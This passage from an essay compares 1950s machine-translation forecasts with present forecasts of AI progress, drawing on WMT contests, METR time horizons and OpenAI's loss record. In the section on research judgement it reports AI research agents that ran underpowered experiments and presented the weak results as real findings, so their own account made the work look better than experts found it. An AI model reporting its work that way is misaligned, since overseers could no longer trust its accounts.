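If the existing methods were largely exhausted, as Troike believed, the funding cut may not explain the lack of progress after 1966. Stanley Petrick, the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, seemed to confirm Troike's view at the 1976 seminar, where he judged that the output he saw was about as good as that of ten years earlier and that the designs had barely changed. Even print readers still worked only with a fixed set of typefaces. But ten years of little funding would also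 have led to such slow progress, so Petrick's verdict doesn't show which explanation is right.

Countries that kept funding the research are a better test of whether money was the main obstacle. If it was, their researchers should have pulled well ahead. The Montreal group did produce a cheap and useful system, but only for weather forecasts, and its researchers expected no general system for years. Large projects in Europe and Japan received public money in the 1980s, but most researchers still analysed sentences by rule. At the end of that decade, a group at IBM broke with this approach and published results from a system that used only statistics drawn from large collections of text. More grants in 1967 for the existing kinds of program would probably not have produced such a system much sooner.

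Troike thought the pause in funding had gone on too long. He argued that by 1976 computers and linguistics had advanced enough to justify a new effort. The one promising project he mentioned, at Berkeley, had just been cut back for lack of funds. The pause probably delayed narrow, practical systems in the United States, and perhaps also the adoption of shared tests, which See recommended ten years before DARPA paid for them.

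A rough calculation shows how much the funding cut could affect a forecast's score. Suppose, for illustration, that useful machine translation arrived in 1976, with Météo and the European Commission's use of Systran. Dostert's main date would then be 17 years too early. ALPAC published its report about seven years after that date, so the cut might have prolonged only the remaining ten years. If steady funding would have halved those ten years, his forecast would still have been about 12 years too early.

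## Scoring the optimists and the sceptics against what happened

Dating useful machine translation to Météo in 1976 is generous to Dostert, because Météo translated only weather forecasts for one language pair, while he had predicted translation in several fields and languages. He didn't specify what would count as success, so the size of his error depends mostly on the criterion a judge picks.

### Dostert's five years under five tests

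The table gives the date when a system first passed each test. It also gives the time from January 1954 to that date, divided by the five years Dostert forecast.

| Test | First passed | Years taken | Multiple of five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough output that specialists in one field chose to use | About 1964 (Georgetown's system at two atomic research centres) | 10 | 2 |
| Output in one narrow field, mostly fit to send out unedited | 1976 (Météo) | 22 | 4.5 |
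| Rough output for the general public | 1997 (Babelfish) | 44 | 9 |
| Output that raters score as equal to professionals' on a test set | 2018 (disputed) or 2024 | 64 or 71 | 13 or 14 |
| Professional quality on any text, without editing | Not by December 2026 | 73 so far | More than 14 |

The 1964 date is the most favourable to Dostert. Hutchins says that the rough translations of the time satisfied many of the people who received them. But few scientists asked for them, and Dostert had aimed for better translations. If his forecast meant technical translations in several languages, about as good as a competent translator's draft, it probably came true between 1997 and 2018. On that reading, it took nine to thirteen times as long as he said, which is probably the fairest score.

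Of the other forecasts made in January 1954, the one about hardware missed by a few years and the ones about language missed by decades. IBM built a special translating machine, the Mark II, and the Air Force was using it by 1964, about five years after the latest date Hurd had given. Dostert had allowed one grammar rule for every 200 words, but the Berkeley project of the early 1970s had about one for every 20 and was still incomplete.

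### From Babelfish to language models

The search company AltaVista opened Babelfish, a free translation website, in December 1997. It ran on Toma's Systran, so a descendant of the Georgetown research did eventually reach the general public. Web pages were already digital, so Babelfish didn't need the print reader that everyone had waited for. Hutchins adds that internet users wanted an immediate answer and cared less about quality.

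Parity with professionals needed a different method. IBM's statistical system of about 1990, called Candide, supplied one. Its developers had come from speech recognition, the field that Pierce had attacked. They trained the program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looks for the English sentence *e* that makes this product largest:

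P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

P(*f* | *e*) is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, and the program estimates it by counting which words tend to appear together in paired sentences. P(*e*) is the probability that anyone would write the English sentence, which the program estimates from English text alone. A clumsy word-for-word rendering can have a high P(*f* | *e*) and still be rejected because its P(*e*) is tiny. The formula treats French as English in code, much as Weaver had treated Russian.

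Statistical systems became the standard after 2000, but they assembled translations from short phrases that often didn't fit together as a sentence. In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical system with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The network processes the whole sentence before producing the translation word by word.

Large language models made paired texts much less important, because they learn mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary writing. GPT-3 was an early example. Farrell (2024) notes in *You, human*, an article for professional translators, that 93 per cent of the words in its training data were English and that nobody had matched the texts with translations.

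### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its neural system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Raters scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine's translations and for professional ones. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because careless rating hides differences.

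Two groups of researchers soon challenged the result. Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare the machine and human translations. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they judged single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they read whole documents. A sentence can look correct by itself but call a company by a different name than the previous sentence did. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and Chinese translated from English is easier to translate back. The human translations were still better on the sentences first written in Chinese.

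Both objections were sound, and the field's main annual contest, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has since changed its tests to meet them. It now gives systems whole documents originally written in the source language. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) cites Toral's and Läubli's work as a reason for that choice.

In the WMT translation contests, raters score a professional human translation alongside the mach translations, without treating it as the right answer. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the contests in which experts had marked every error. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. For English to German, the two human translations came 6th and 9th out of 19.

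Experts found at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. The worst case was Chinese to English in 2023, where the human version came 12th of 16, so a system can reach "parity" there by matching a weak translator. The dispute hardly affects Dostert's score, since moving the date from 2018 to 2024 only raises the multiple from 13 to 14, but it matters much more for judging how good machine translation is now.

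### Results from 2025 and 2026

For WMT's 2025 contest the organisers picked difficult source texts on purpose, and raters scored translations in sixteen language pairs. Professional human translations were available for fifteen of them. The official results divide as follows:

| Result in 2025 | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| Human ahead of every system | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese; Japanese to Chinese |
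| Human level with the best systems | English to Korean |
| At least one system ahead of the human | English to Bhojpuri, Chinese, Czech, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. From English to Russian, it scored 83.4 out of 100 against 70.5 for the human translation, and eight other systems also scored higher than the human. From English to Icelandic, a language with far less text to learn from, the human scored 87.5 and Gemini 77.6. For Maasai, Gemini scored slightly higher than the human, 9.8 to 9.6, but systems often produced Swahili instead, and Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable.

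The raters' scores deserve some suspicion. Where several raters scored the same passages, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai, with Chinese at 0.23. A researcher with translation experience checked some of the Serbian scores and found that raters had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. When the researcher rescored 40 documents, Gemini still scored clearly higher than the human translation, although the human translation had slightly more passages that were both idiomatic and faithful. The organisers also caution that their translators' work was not necessarily checked as a published book or sworn translation would be.

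*North Small Translate* (2026), which introduces a translation model from the company Cohere, calls a 2024 test set covering 55 languages and dialects mostly "solved" by the top systems, and significantly easier than the 2026 WMT test set. WMT planned to have people compare translations from every entry in its 2026 contest. Entrants had moved a long way from writing rules. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several versions of each passage in all 23 translation directions, then had language models compare the versions in pairs and vote for the best.

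The clearest evidence of what machine translation still gets wrong is in *Last Translation Benchmark*, by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026). They invited speakers of 109 languages to submit texts that leading systems mistranslate, each with a correct translation and a written rule for spotting the error. They accepted an example only if all but two of about ten systems failed it. On the 911 texts they chose for evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol about 32 per cent and Google Translate about 2 per cent.

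Contributors were looking for failures, so these rates don't measure the quality of ordinary translations. They do show that machines can't yet translate every text at a professional level. The benchmark also casts doubt on parity scores. When bilingual raters judged a sample without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81 points and Gemini's 77. After they read the rules, the scores were 91 and 68. Raters can evidently miss important errors when they don't know what to look for, but the human translations had an advantage because the same contributors wrote both them and the rules.

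### The sceptics about the near term

ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation of general scientific text. Ten years later, Petrick found little improvement. Météo did not handle general text, and the public had no general machine translator until 31 years after the report. ALPAC was right about the near term by a wide margin. Its description of machine translation at the time is easier to dispute, since a few scientists were already choosing unedited machine output.

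Yngve's caution before Congress in 1960 was also right, as was Edward Cannon's warning at the same hearings that a machine with a translator's knowledge would cost too much "for many decades to come". Cannon's is perhaps the most impressive of the early forecasts because it gave a rough timescale that proved about right. ALPAC and Yngve took less risk. Someone who repeated "not soon" every year from 1966 would have been right for a long time, but would have given no warning when the change came.

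Neither Wiener nor Weaver gave a date, so their views can only be scored as claims about what was possible. Wiener doubted that machine translation could work at all, and for the major languages he was wrong. Weaver thought imperfect translation was almost surely attainable, and he was right.

### Testing the pen sentence

Bar-Hillel made the strongest sceptical claim, that "no existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of "pen" in his story about Little John's toy box. He assumed that human readers would get it right.

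In May 1959, Ellis read the sentence "The box was in the pen" aloud to four British and four American listeners (*Human Translateability Test*, 1959). The sentence alone baffled them, and one asked whether the pen was for writing or for pigs. After hearing the whole passage, all eight said it was a playpen. Afterwards they agreed that the test was unfair, because if Little John, the boy in the passage, lived on a farm, it could still be a pig-pen.

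Early neural systems did badly on ambiguous sentences like Bar-Hillel's. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested them on 1,200 items, each with an ambiguous sentence and two translations, only one of which made sense. The systems picked the sensible translation at most 60.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. On a stricter measure of consistency, they reached no more than 31 per cent. Bar-Hillel's claim would therefore have looked fairly safe in 2020, even though Microsoft had announced human parity two years earlier.

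Farrell tried translating the original passage into Italian in 2024. Google Translate and DeepL both translated "pen" as "recinto", an enclosure such as a sheep pen, which Ellis's listeners would have accepted. GPT-4, the most capable of the three at most other tasks, used "penna", the writing tool. This was an informal trial of one passage, and because the passage is famous, a system's training data might have included it with an explanation.

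New sentences are better evidence. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example containing the ambiguous word "blaze", which DeepL mistranslated into Chinese and the language model BLOOMZ translated correctly. The *Last Translation Benchmark* reprints a more demanding case from the WMT test set of 2026, in which someone says that "he" was enthusiastic and "travelling beautifully" that day. The speaker is evidently talking about a racehorse, though the text never mentions one. Google Translate's Czech version said he was making a journey, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both translated the phrase as running.

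The same two models also failed on the short sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all used the Czech word for a female nurse, even though the holders of a men's record are men. Words with several meanings are still the most common difficulty in the benchmark after metaphors and references to a particular culture, with 946 examples.

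### How programs acquired the encyclopedia

The universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel dismissed was one that people would have to write. A language model gets its knowledge in another way:

1. The model sees part of a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next.
2. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that does come next, and slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make that word more probable.
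3. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. In that writing, children leave toys in pens, farmers keep pigs in them, and people carry them in their pockets. Nobody ever has to state that a playpen is bigger than a toy box.
4. When the model translates, it represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. "Pen" near "toy box" and "Little John" gets a different list from "pen" near "ink", and the difference makes one Italian word more probable than the other.

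Bar-Hillel's argument that people know infinitely many facts does not apply to this method, because the model stores no list of facts and applies the same numbers to sentences that nobody has written before. Consistent with this, Liu, Wang and colleagues found in experiments reported in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that giving translation systems knowledge from such general training was an effective way to improve their common sense.

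Farrell does not accept that Bar-Hillel was wrong. He argues that a computer has only the neighbouring words to work with, while a person also knows the situation and can infer new facts. In his example, GPT-4 repeatedly gave a literal translation of the Italian title of *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, which means "Brian of Nazareth". He may be right that the program has no knowledge of how big things are. But Bar-Hillel claimed that a program could not pick the right meaning, and programs now regularly do, whatever their method.

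Bar-Hillel also doubted that a machine would draw an inference in the same circumstances as a person, and this doubt has held up better. The nurse sentence is a failure of that kind, since a model that can translate the sentence presumably has the information that men run in men's races. When Zouhar and colleagues gave models the rule for each example before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 per cent, though some of that rise means little because many of the rules give away the answer. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate reached only 13 per cent, which suggests that they often fail to identify the difficulty.

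The last step of his argument, that occasional errors of this kind put a machine below a qualified translator, holds only if qualified translators don't also sometimes get sentences wrong. The WMT experts found errors in the professional translations for every language pair they checked, so occasional errors cannot be enough to put a machine below the professional standard.

### A split verdict on Bar-Hillel

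Bar-Hillel judged the timing better than everyone who disagreed with him. After his first warning, in 1951, machines took about seventy years to match professional translators even on test sets. He also gave good advice, writing that practical machine translation should not wait for the solution of problems "many orders of magnitude more difficult" than building aids for translators.

He also made a remarkably good guess in 1953, that the job might need trillions of bits of storage, programs that learned, or both. TowerPlus-72B, a system in the 2025 contest, has 72 billion adjustable numbers, all of them learned. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 1.15 trillion bits.

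His forecast that a machine able to translate a novel well was millennia away looks much worse. In 2025, WMT's raters gave the best systems their highest marks for fiction, including 98 out of 100 for translations from English into both Chinese and Japanese. The English text was an amateur story published online, and the organisers warn that raters who look for errors may not notice when a translation loses the author's voice. These scores don't establish that machines now translate novels as well as good literary translators do, but they make an estimate of millennia implausible.

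Bar-Hillel, the strongest of the sceptics, shared Dostert's assumption that people would write down the rules and facts a computer needed. Dostert wrongly expected this to take about five years. Bar-Hillel saw that it would never end, but wrongly concluded in 1960 that no program could do the work. A sponsor who listened to Bar-Hillel would have been right to ignore Dostert's date, but would have had no reason to expect Candide thirty years later. Yet in 1951 Bar-Hillel had himself named word statistics and machine learning as possible ways forward.

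## Which causes of the failure are present in AI today

Language models learn from text the rules and facts that Dostert and Bar-Hillel expected people to write down, so writing them by hand is no longer an obstacle. But a badly chosen test or a forecaster's financial interest can make a forecast about any technology unreliable, including current forecasts about AGI.

Many of the shortest AI timelines depend on AI taking over AI research and then improving itself faster and faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that forecasts of explosive progress depend on this step. Much of the evidence on AI progress comes from programming and research, so it is more relevant to these forecasts than to claims about AI doing everything a person can do.

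### Who chooses the tests

In the 1954 demonstration, the developers chose the sentences their system translated. AI companies would repeat this mistake if they chose the tasks by which the public judges their models, or trained the models on those tasks beforehand.

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI, sets the best-known test. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

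Open problems in mathematics can provide an even cleaner test, because mathematicians posed many of them long before anyone could have chosen them to make a computer look good. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports that one of the company's models has begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

However, most tests use work that a computer can mark, and companies train their models on the same kind of work. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for each answer that passes a check, so training is concentrated on tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

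Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark and workplace performance, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own offices. He estimated from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. That is 133 times the length of about 12 minutes that he derived from OpenAI's internal figures. The ratio fell to 33 when he compared benchmark and internal results for the same models.

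Some of the 33-fold gap may come from tasks that no agent could finish, an objection Naam lists. Suppose 15 per cent of the tasks employees assign are impossible as given, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. An agent would then have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). On METR's tasks, where people have usually shown that the work can be done, it would need to complete only 80 per cent. Nobody has published the actual share of impossible tasks.

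The internal figures are also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff gave to AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

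This cause is partly present. Dostert's team could make sure that every sentence was translated correctly, while AI companies don't control METR's tasks or open problems in mathematics. But someone who takes "27 hours" to apply to office work in general is making a smaller version of the mistake readers made in 1954.

### What counts as success

Machine translation researchers in the 1950s never agreed on what counted as success. The same problem exists today if people can look at the same AI system and disagree about whether a forecast has come true.

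OpenAI gave a good example in September 2026. In the autumn of 2025, it had set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by the following September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". The post defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

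The definition doesn't include a success rate. A month later, OpenAI's agents were finishing about a third of tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so they could presumably finish some longer ones too. The published figures are therefore consistent with saying that OpenAI met its date, but also with saying that it missed, if an intern is expected to usually get the job done.

Anthropic wrote a more careful criterion for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, read Anthropic's policy alongside her colleagues' assessment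 of the company and concluded that it had already met this threshold.

Even a precise measure requires a choice of pass mark. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's usual 50 per cent is arbitrary, and that a pass mark of 80 or 95 per cent would leave plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks. He is right that a system that fails half the time can't work alone. But a low pass mark does not by itself create a trend, and the figures from OpenAI's offices rose sharply at fixed task lengths. His objection matters most for forecasts that AI will replace workers, because employers care how often the work is wrong.

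Researchers have therefore settled the criteria for many separate tasks, and a machine-checked proof leaves almost nothing to argue about. But they have no agreed test for an "intern" or for AGI, so this cause, too, is partly present. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which prompted Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). Nobody could score his remark, just as nobody could have scored "important functional areas".

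### How much difficulty remains

Dostert never measured how much his chosen sentences differed from ordinary text. A forecaster today would need to know which level of ability counts as the goal and how much harder that is than what models already do.

Equal steps along the time-horizon scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. For a model, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one, but difficulty climbed steadily beyond half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This makes the early part of METR's trend look more impressive than it was. It does not account for the recent part, because the best models already had time horizons above five hours at the start of 2026.

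The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for METR often knowing only roughly how long a task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

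Time horizons are also getting harder to measure as they lengthen. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR has since added longer tasks, but having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

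The larger difficulty is that no one has shown what horizon would amount to AGI, or whether any would. Long software tasks require persistence, but research also requires the judgement to pick a good question and abandon a bad idea. To test that judgement directly, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results.

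The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas close to the authors' own but dismissed them after trying them on small sets of made-up or hand-picked data, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without receiving an acceptance, and added caveats to the text rather than changing their approach. Both finished with more than half the budget unused.

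The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. But the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, and a repeat of one trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of them. The agents had also run experiments too small to settle anything, then presented the negative results as real findings in their final papers. Someone who relied on the agents' own account would have thought better of the work than the experts did.

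METR's newest tests include work of this sort. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff still rated the latest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is real improvement, but it can't be extrapolated like a doubling time because it is a change between two verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will stay difficult to establish.

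Epoch AI has begun to list the research work that AI cannot yet do. It divided an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI can already do it. No one in the 1950s drew up a comparable list for translation. Epoch calls its list a first attempt and says it may have missed tasks entirely.

This cause is present today, though in a milder form than in 1954. Researchers have measured a great deal about the work that AI does well. Unlike Dostert, they know which part is hard, but they don't know how hard it is.

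### The first-step fallacy

The general version of this worry predates language models. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called it the first-step fallacy in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) and credited the name to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success is the first step on a path to the goal, like assuming that someone who has climbed a hill can reach the sky by continuing.

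Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, applied the idea to modern AI in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argued that people describe each success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, as if the two were on one continuum, and that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense. Her argument applies well to the time-horizon chart. A year of human work may include things that no number of one-day tasks contains, yet readers who see the line pass an hour and then a day are inclined to extend it to a month and a year.

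People apply the term "AI" to chess programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says that lumping these together suggests a single technology that can do everything, and so makes progress in one look like progress in all.

Both arguments have weakened somewhat since developers began to use one model for many jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the remark about the racehorse correctly and also wrote and ran the experiments for one of the failed research papers, though it wasn't built specifically for either job. Models still make common-sense errors, such as the female nurses who held a men's record, but sentences like Bar-Hillel's are no longer impossible for programs to translate.

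This weakens Mitchell's example more than her logic. Even if models have got past much of the common-sense obstacle she expected, another could still lie ahead, and research judgement is the obvious candidate. Steady improvement on the ability that critics say is missing would be the best answer to the fallacy. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models on more papers. The comparison with 1954 would grow stronger if those models also did all the engineering and got the same poor marks, but it would lose most of its remaining force if the authors began to accept the papers.

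### Whether the method scales

The 1954 program couldn't grow because each new word created exceptions for the old ones. Today the equivalent would be a training method that stopped producing better models as developers added data and computing power.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the best record yet for testing this. In his post, Pachocki gives a figure called log-perplexity for the company's base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

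1. Show the model the start of a text, such as "I really like", and look up the probability it gave to the word that comes next, "chocolate".
2. Take the natural logarithm of that probability and drop the minus sign.
3. Do this for every word or piece of a word in the text, and average the results.

Lower scores mean better predictions. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. At these scores, the models typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively (e^−0.99, e^−0.91 and e^−0.76).

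Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Based on the usual formulas relating loss to computing power, they would have expected a slowdown.

The record has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces, which can change the score even if ability stays the same. But longer pieces are generally harder to guess, so that change would tend to make progress look smaller, and it came well before the steep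 fall in 2026. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against computing power, which would show whether OpenAI found better methods or just used more of it.

Mowshowitz also observes that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Someone who relied on it in late 2025 would have concluded that AI had nearly stalled, even though other kinds of training were making the models much more useful. The figure is also a poor guide to how far there is left to go. Measured in bits, the unit used earlier for Bar-Hillel's sentences, uncertainty fell from 1.43 to 1.10 per piece of text, but part of the remainder is unpredictable for anyone, and nobody knows how large that part is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

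Still, the old cause of failure, a method that stopped improving, is absent today. Georgetown gave up its method within three years. Nearly four years after GPT-3.5, the same basic method of prediction was improving faster than before, on a far wider range of text than anyone could write rules for. It may yet stop improving, but nothing in the record suggests it has.

### The missing component

Dostert's plan needed a print reader that nobody had built. AI developers already have working chips and data centres and mainly want more of them. But the shortest AI timelines assume an automated researcher, which, like Dostert's print reader, has yet to be built.

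Part of the automation of AI research already works, unlike the print reader. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main result, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

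Cotra worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, and the two growth rates add. If each contributed 1 before, the total was 2. To double it to 4 with computing power still contributing 1, methods must contribute 3. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. In her simple model both matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of the work. If the supply of computing power does not speed up, the work must increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
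3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the true figure may be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12.

The square root is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If progress grew with the 0.7 power of the work instead, a threefold speed-up in methods would need less than a fivefold increase in work. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, and outsiders can't check METR's reasons for believing this. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

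A speed-up of this size is compatible with the failed papers. At Anthropic, people can choose the questions while agents do the engineering, and OpenAI says its own staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But if judgement takes up 10 per cent of a researcher's time and AI cuts the time for everything else to zero, research goes at most ten times faster until AI can supply the judgement too.

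Computing power for experiments might become a limit sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without any sign of a shortage rules out the strictest version of this view, in which extra research work achieves almost nothing without extra chips. He thinks a shortage could still appear later. This cause is therefore partly present, because the component exists as a fast and tireless assistant but the forecasts that depend on it usually assume it can do a colleague's work.

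### Forecasters with something to sell

Dostert wanted grants and IBM wanted publicity. AI companies have similar incentives, since they sell the product whose future they predict and use those predictions to raise money. Anthropic's statement that it might soon see dramatically accelerated progress appeared in the document inviting the public to buy its shares. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI can already automate a major component of AI research.

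The habit goes back at least to 1955, the year after Dostert's demonstration. Bender points out that John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal that year, partly because they needed a label that would appeal to their funder.

Companies also decide what outsiders may see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. Bar-Hillel had told Lukjanow's group to publish its program or let outsiders choose the text. Anthropic's position is better than Lukjanow's because METR's staff saw the evidence and were free to publish their main conclusions, but the public still has to take the reasoning on trust.

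OpenAI has published some unfavourable results about its own agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the company's figures that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75 per cent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. The article also says that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. IBM's translation program had a vocabulary of only 250 words, so the company could not have used it for its own correspondence. OpenAI, by contrast, evidently believes its agents are worth the expense, although its timeline forecasts may still be wrong.

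In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender warned readers against the companies' claims of summer 2026. They argued that the reported break-ins by AI models mostly showed poor security, and that the mathematical results were less novel than they seemed. These points were fair to check. In mathematics, though, other mathematicians can check a published proof whoever released it, so nobody has to take a company's word for a result.

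This cause is clearly present today, and far more money is at stake than in 1954. This financial interest gives readers good reason to discount an AI company's predictions, but little reason to discount a proof or a test that someone else ran. Not everyone who expects rapid progress has something to sell. Cotra, who works at a non-profit, forecast in January 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and by March she thought she had been much too cautious.

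| Cause of the early failure | Best evidence that it is present | Best evidence that it is absent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers chose the tests | Tests and training both favour work that a computer can mark | METR sets its own tasks, and mathematicians posed their open problems without AI in mind | Partial |
| No agreed measure of success | OpenAI judged for itself that it had a "research intern" | Time horizons and checked proofs have fixed criteria | Partial |
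| Nobody had measured the remaining difficulty | No scale exists for research judgement, and no horizon is known to equal AGI | Models have improved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar | Present |
| The method did not scale | OpenAI's loss record hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | It fell about seven times faster in 2026 | Absent |
| The plan relied on missing equipment | Short timelines assume an automated researcher | AI has probably helped to double the pace at Anthropic | Partial |
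| Forecasters had a stake | Anthropic withheld evidence around the time of its share sale | OpenAI published its agents' weak results | Present |

### What has no counterpart in 1954

AI in 2026 does differ from machine translation in 1954, but only some of the differences help to predict when AGI will arrive. People who find the comparison no longer persuasive can accept every verdict in the table and still argue that the differences matter more than the similarities.

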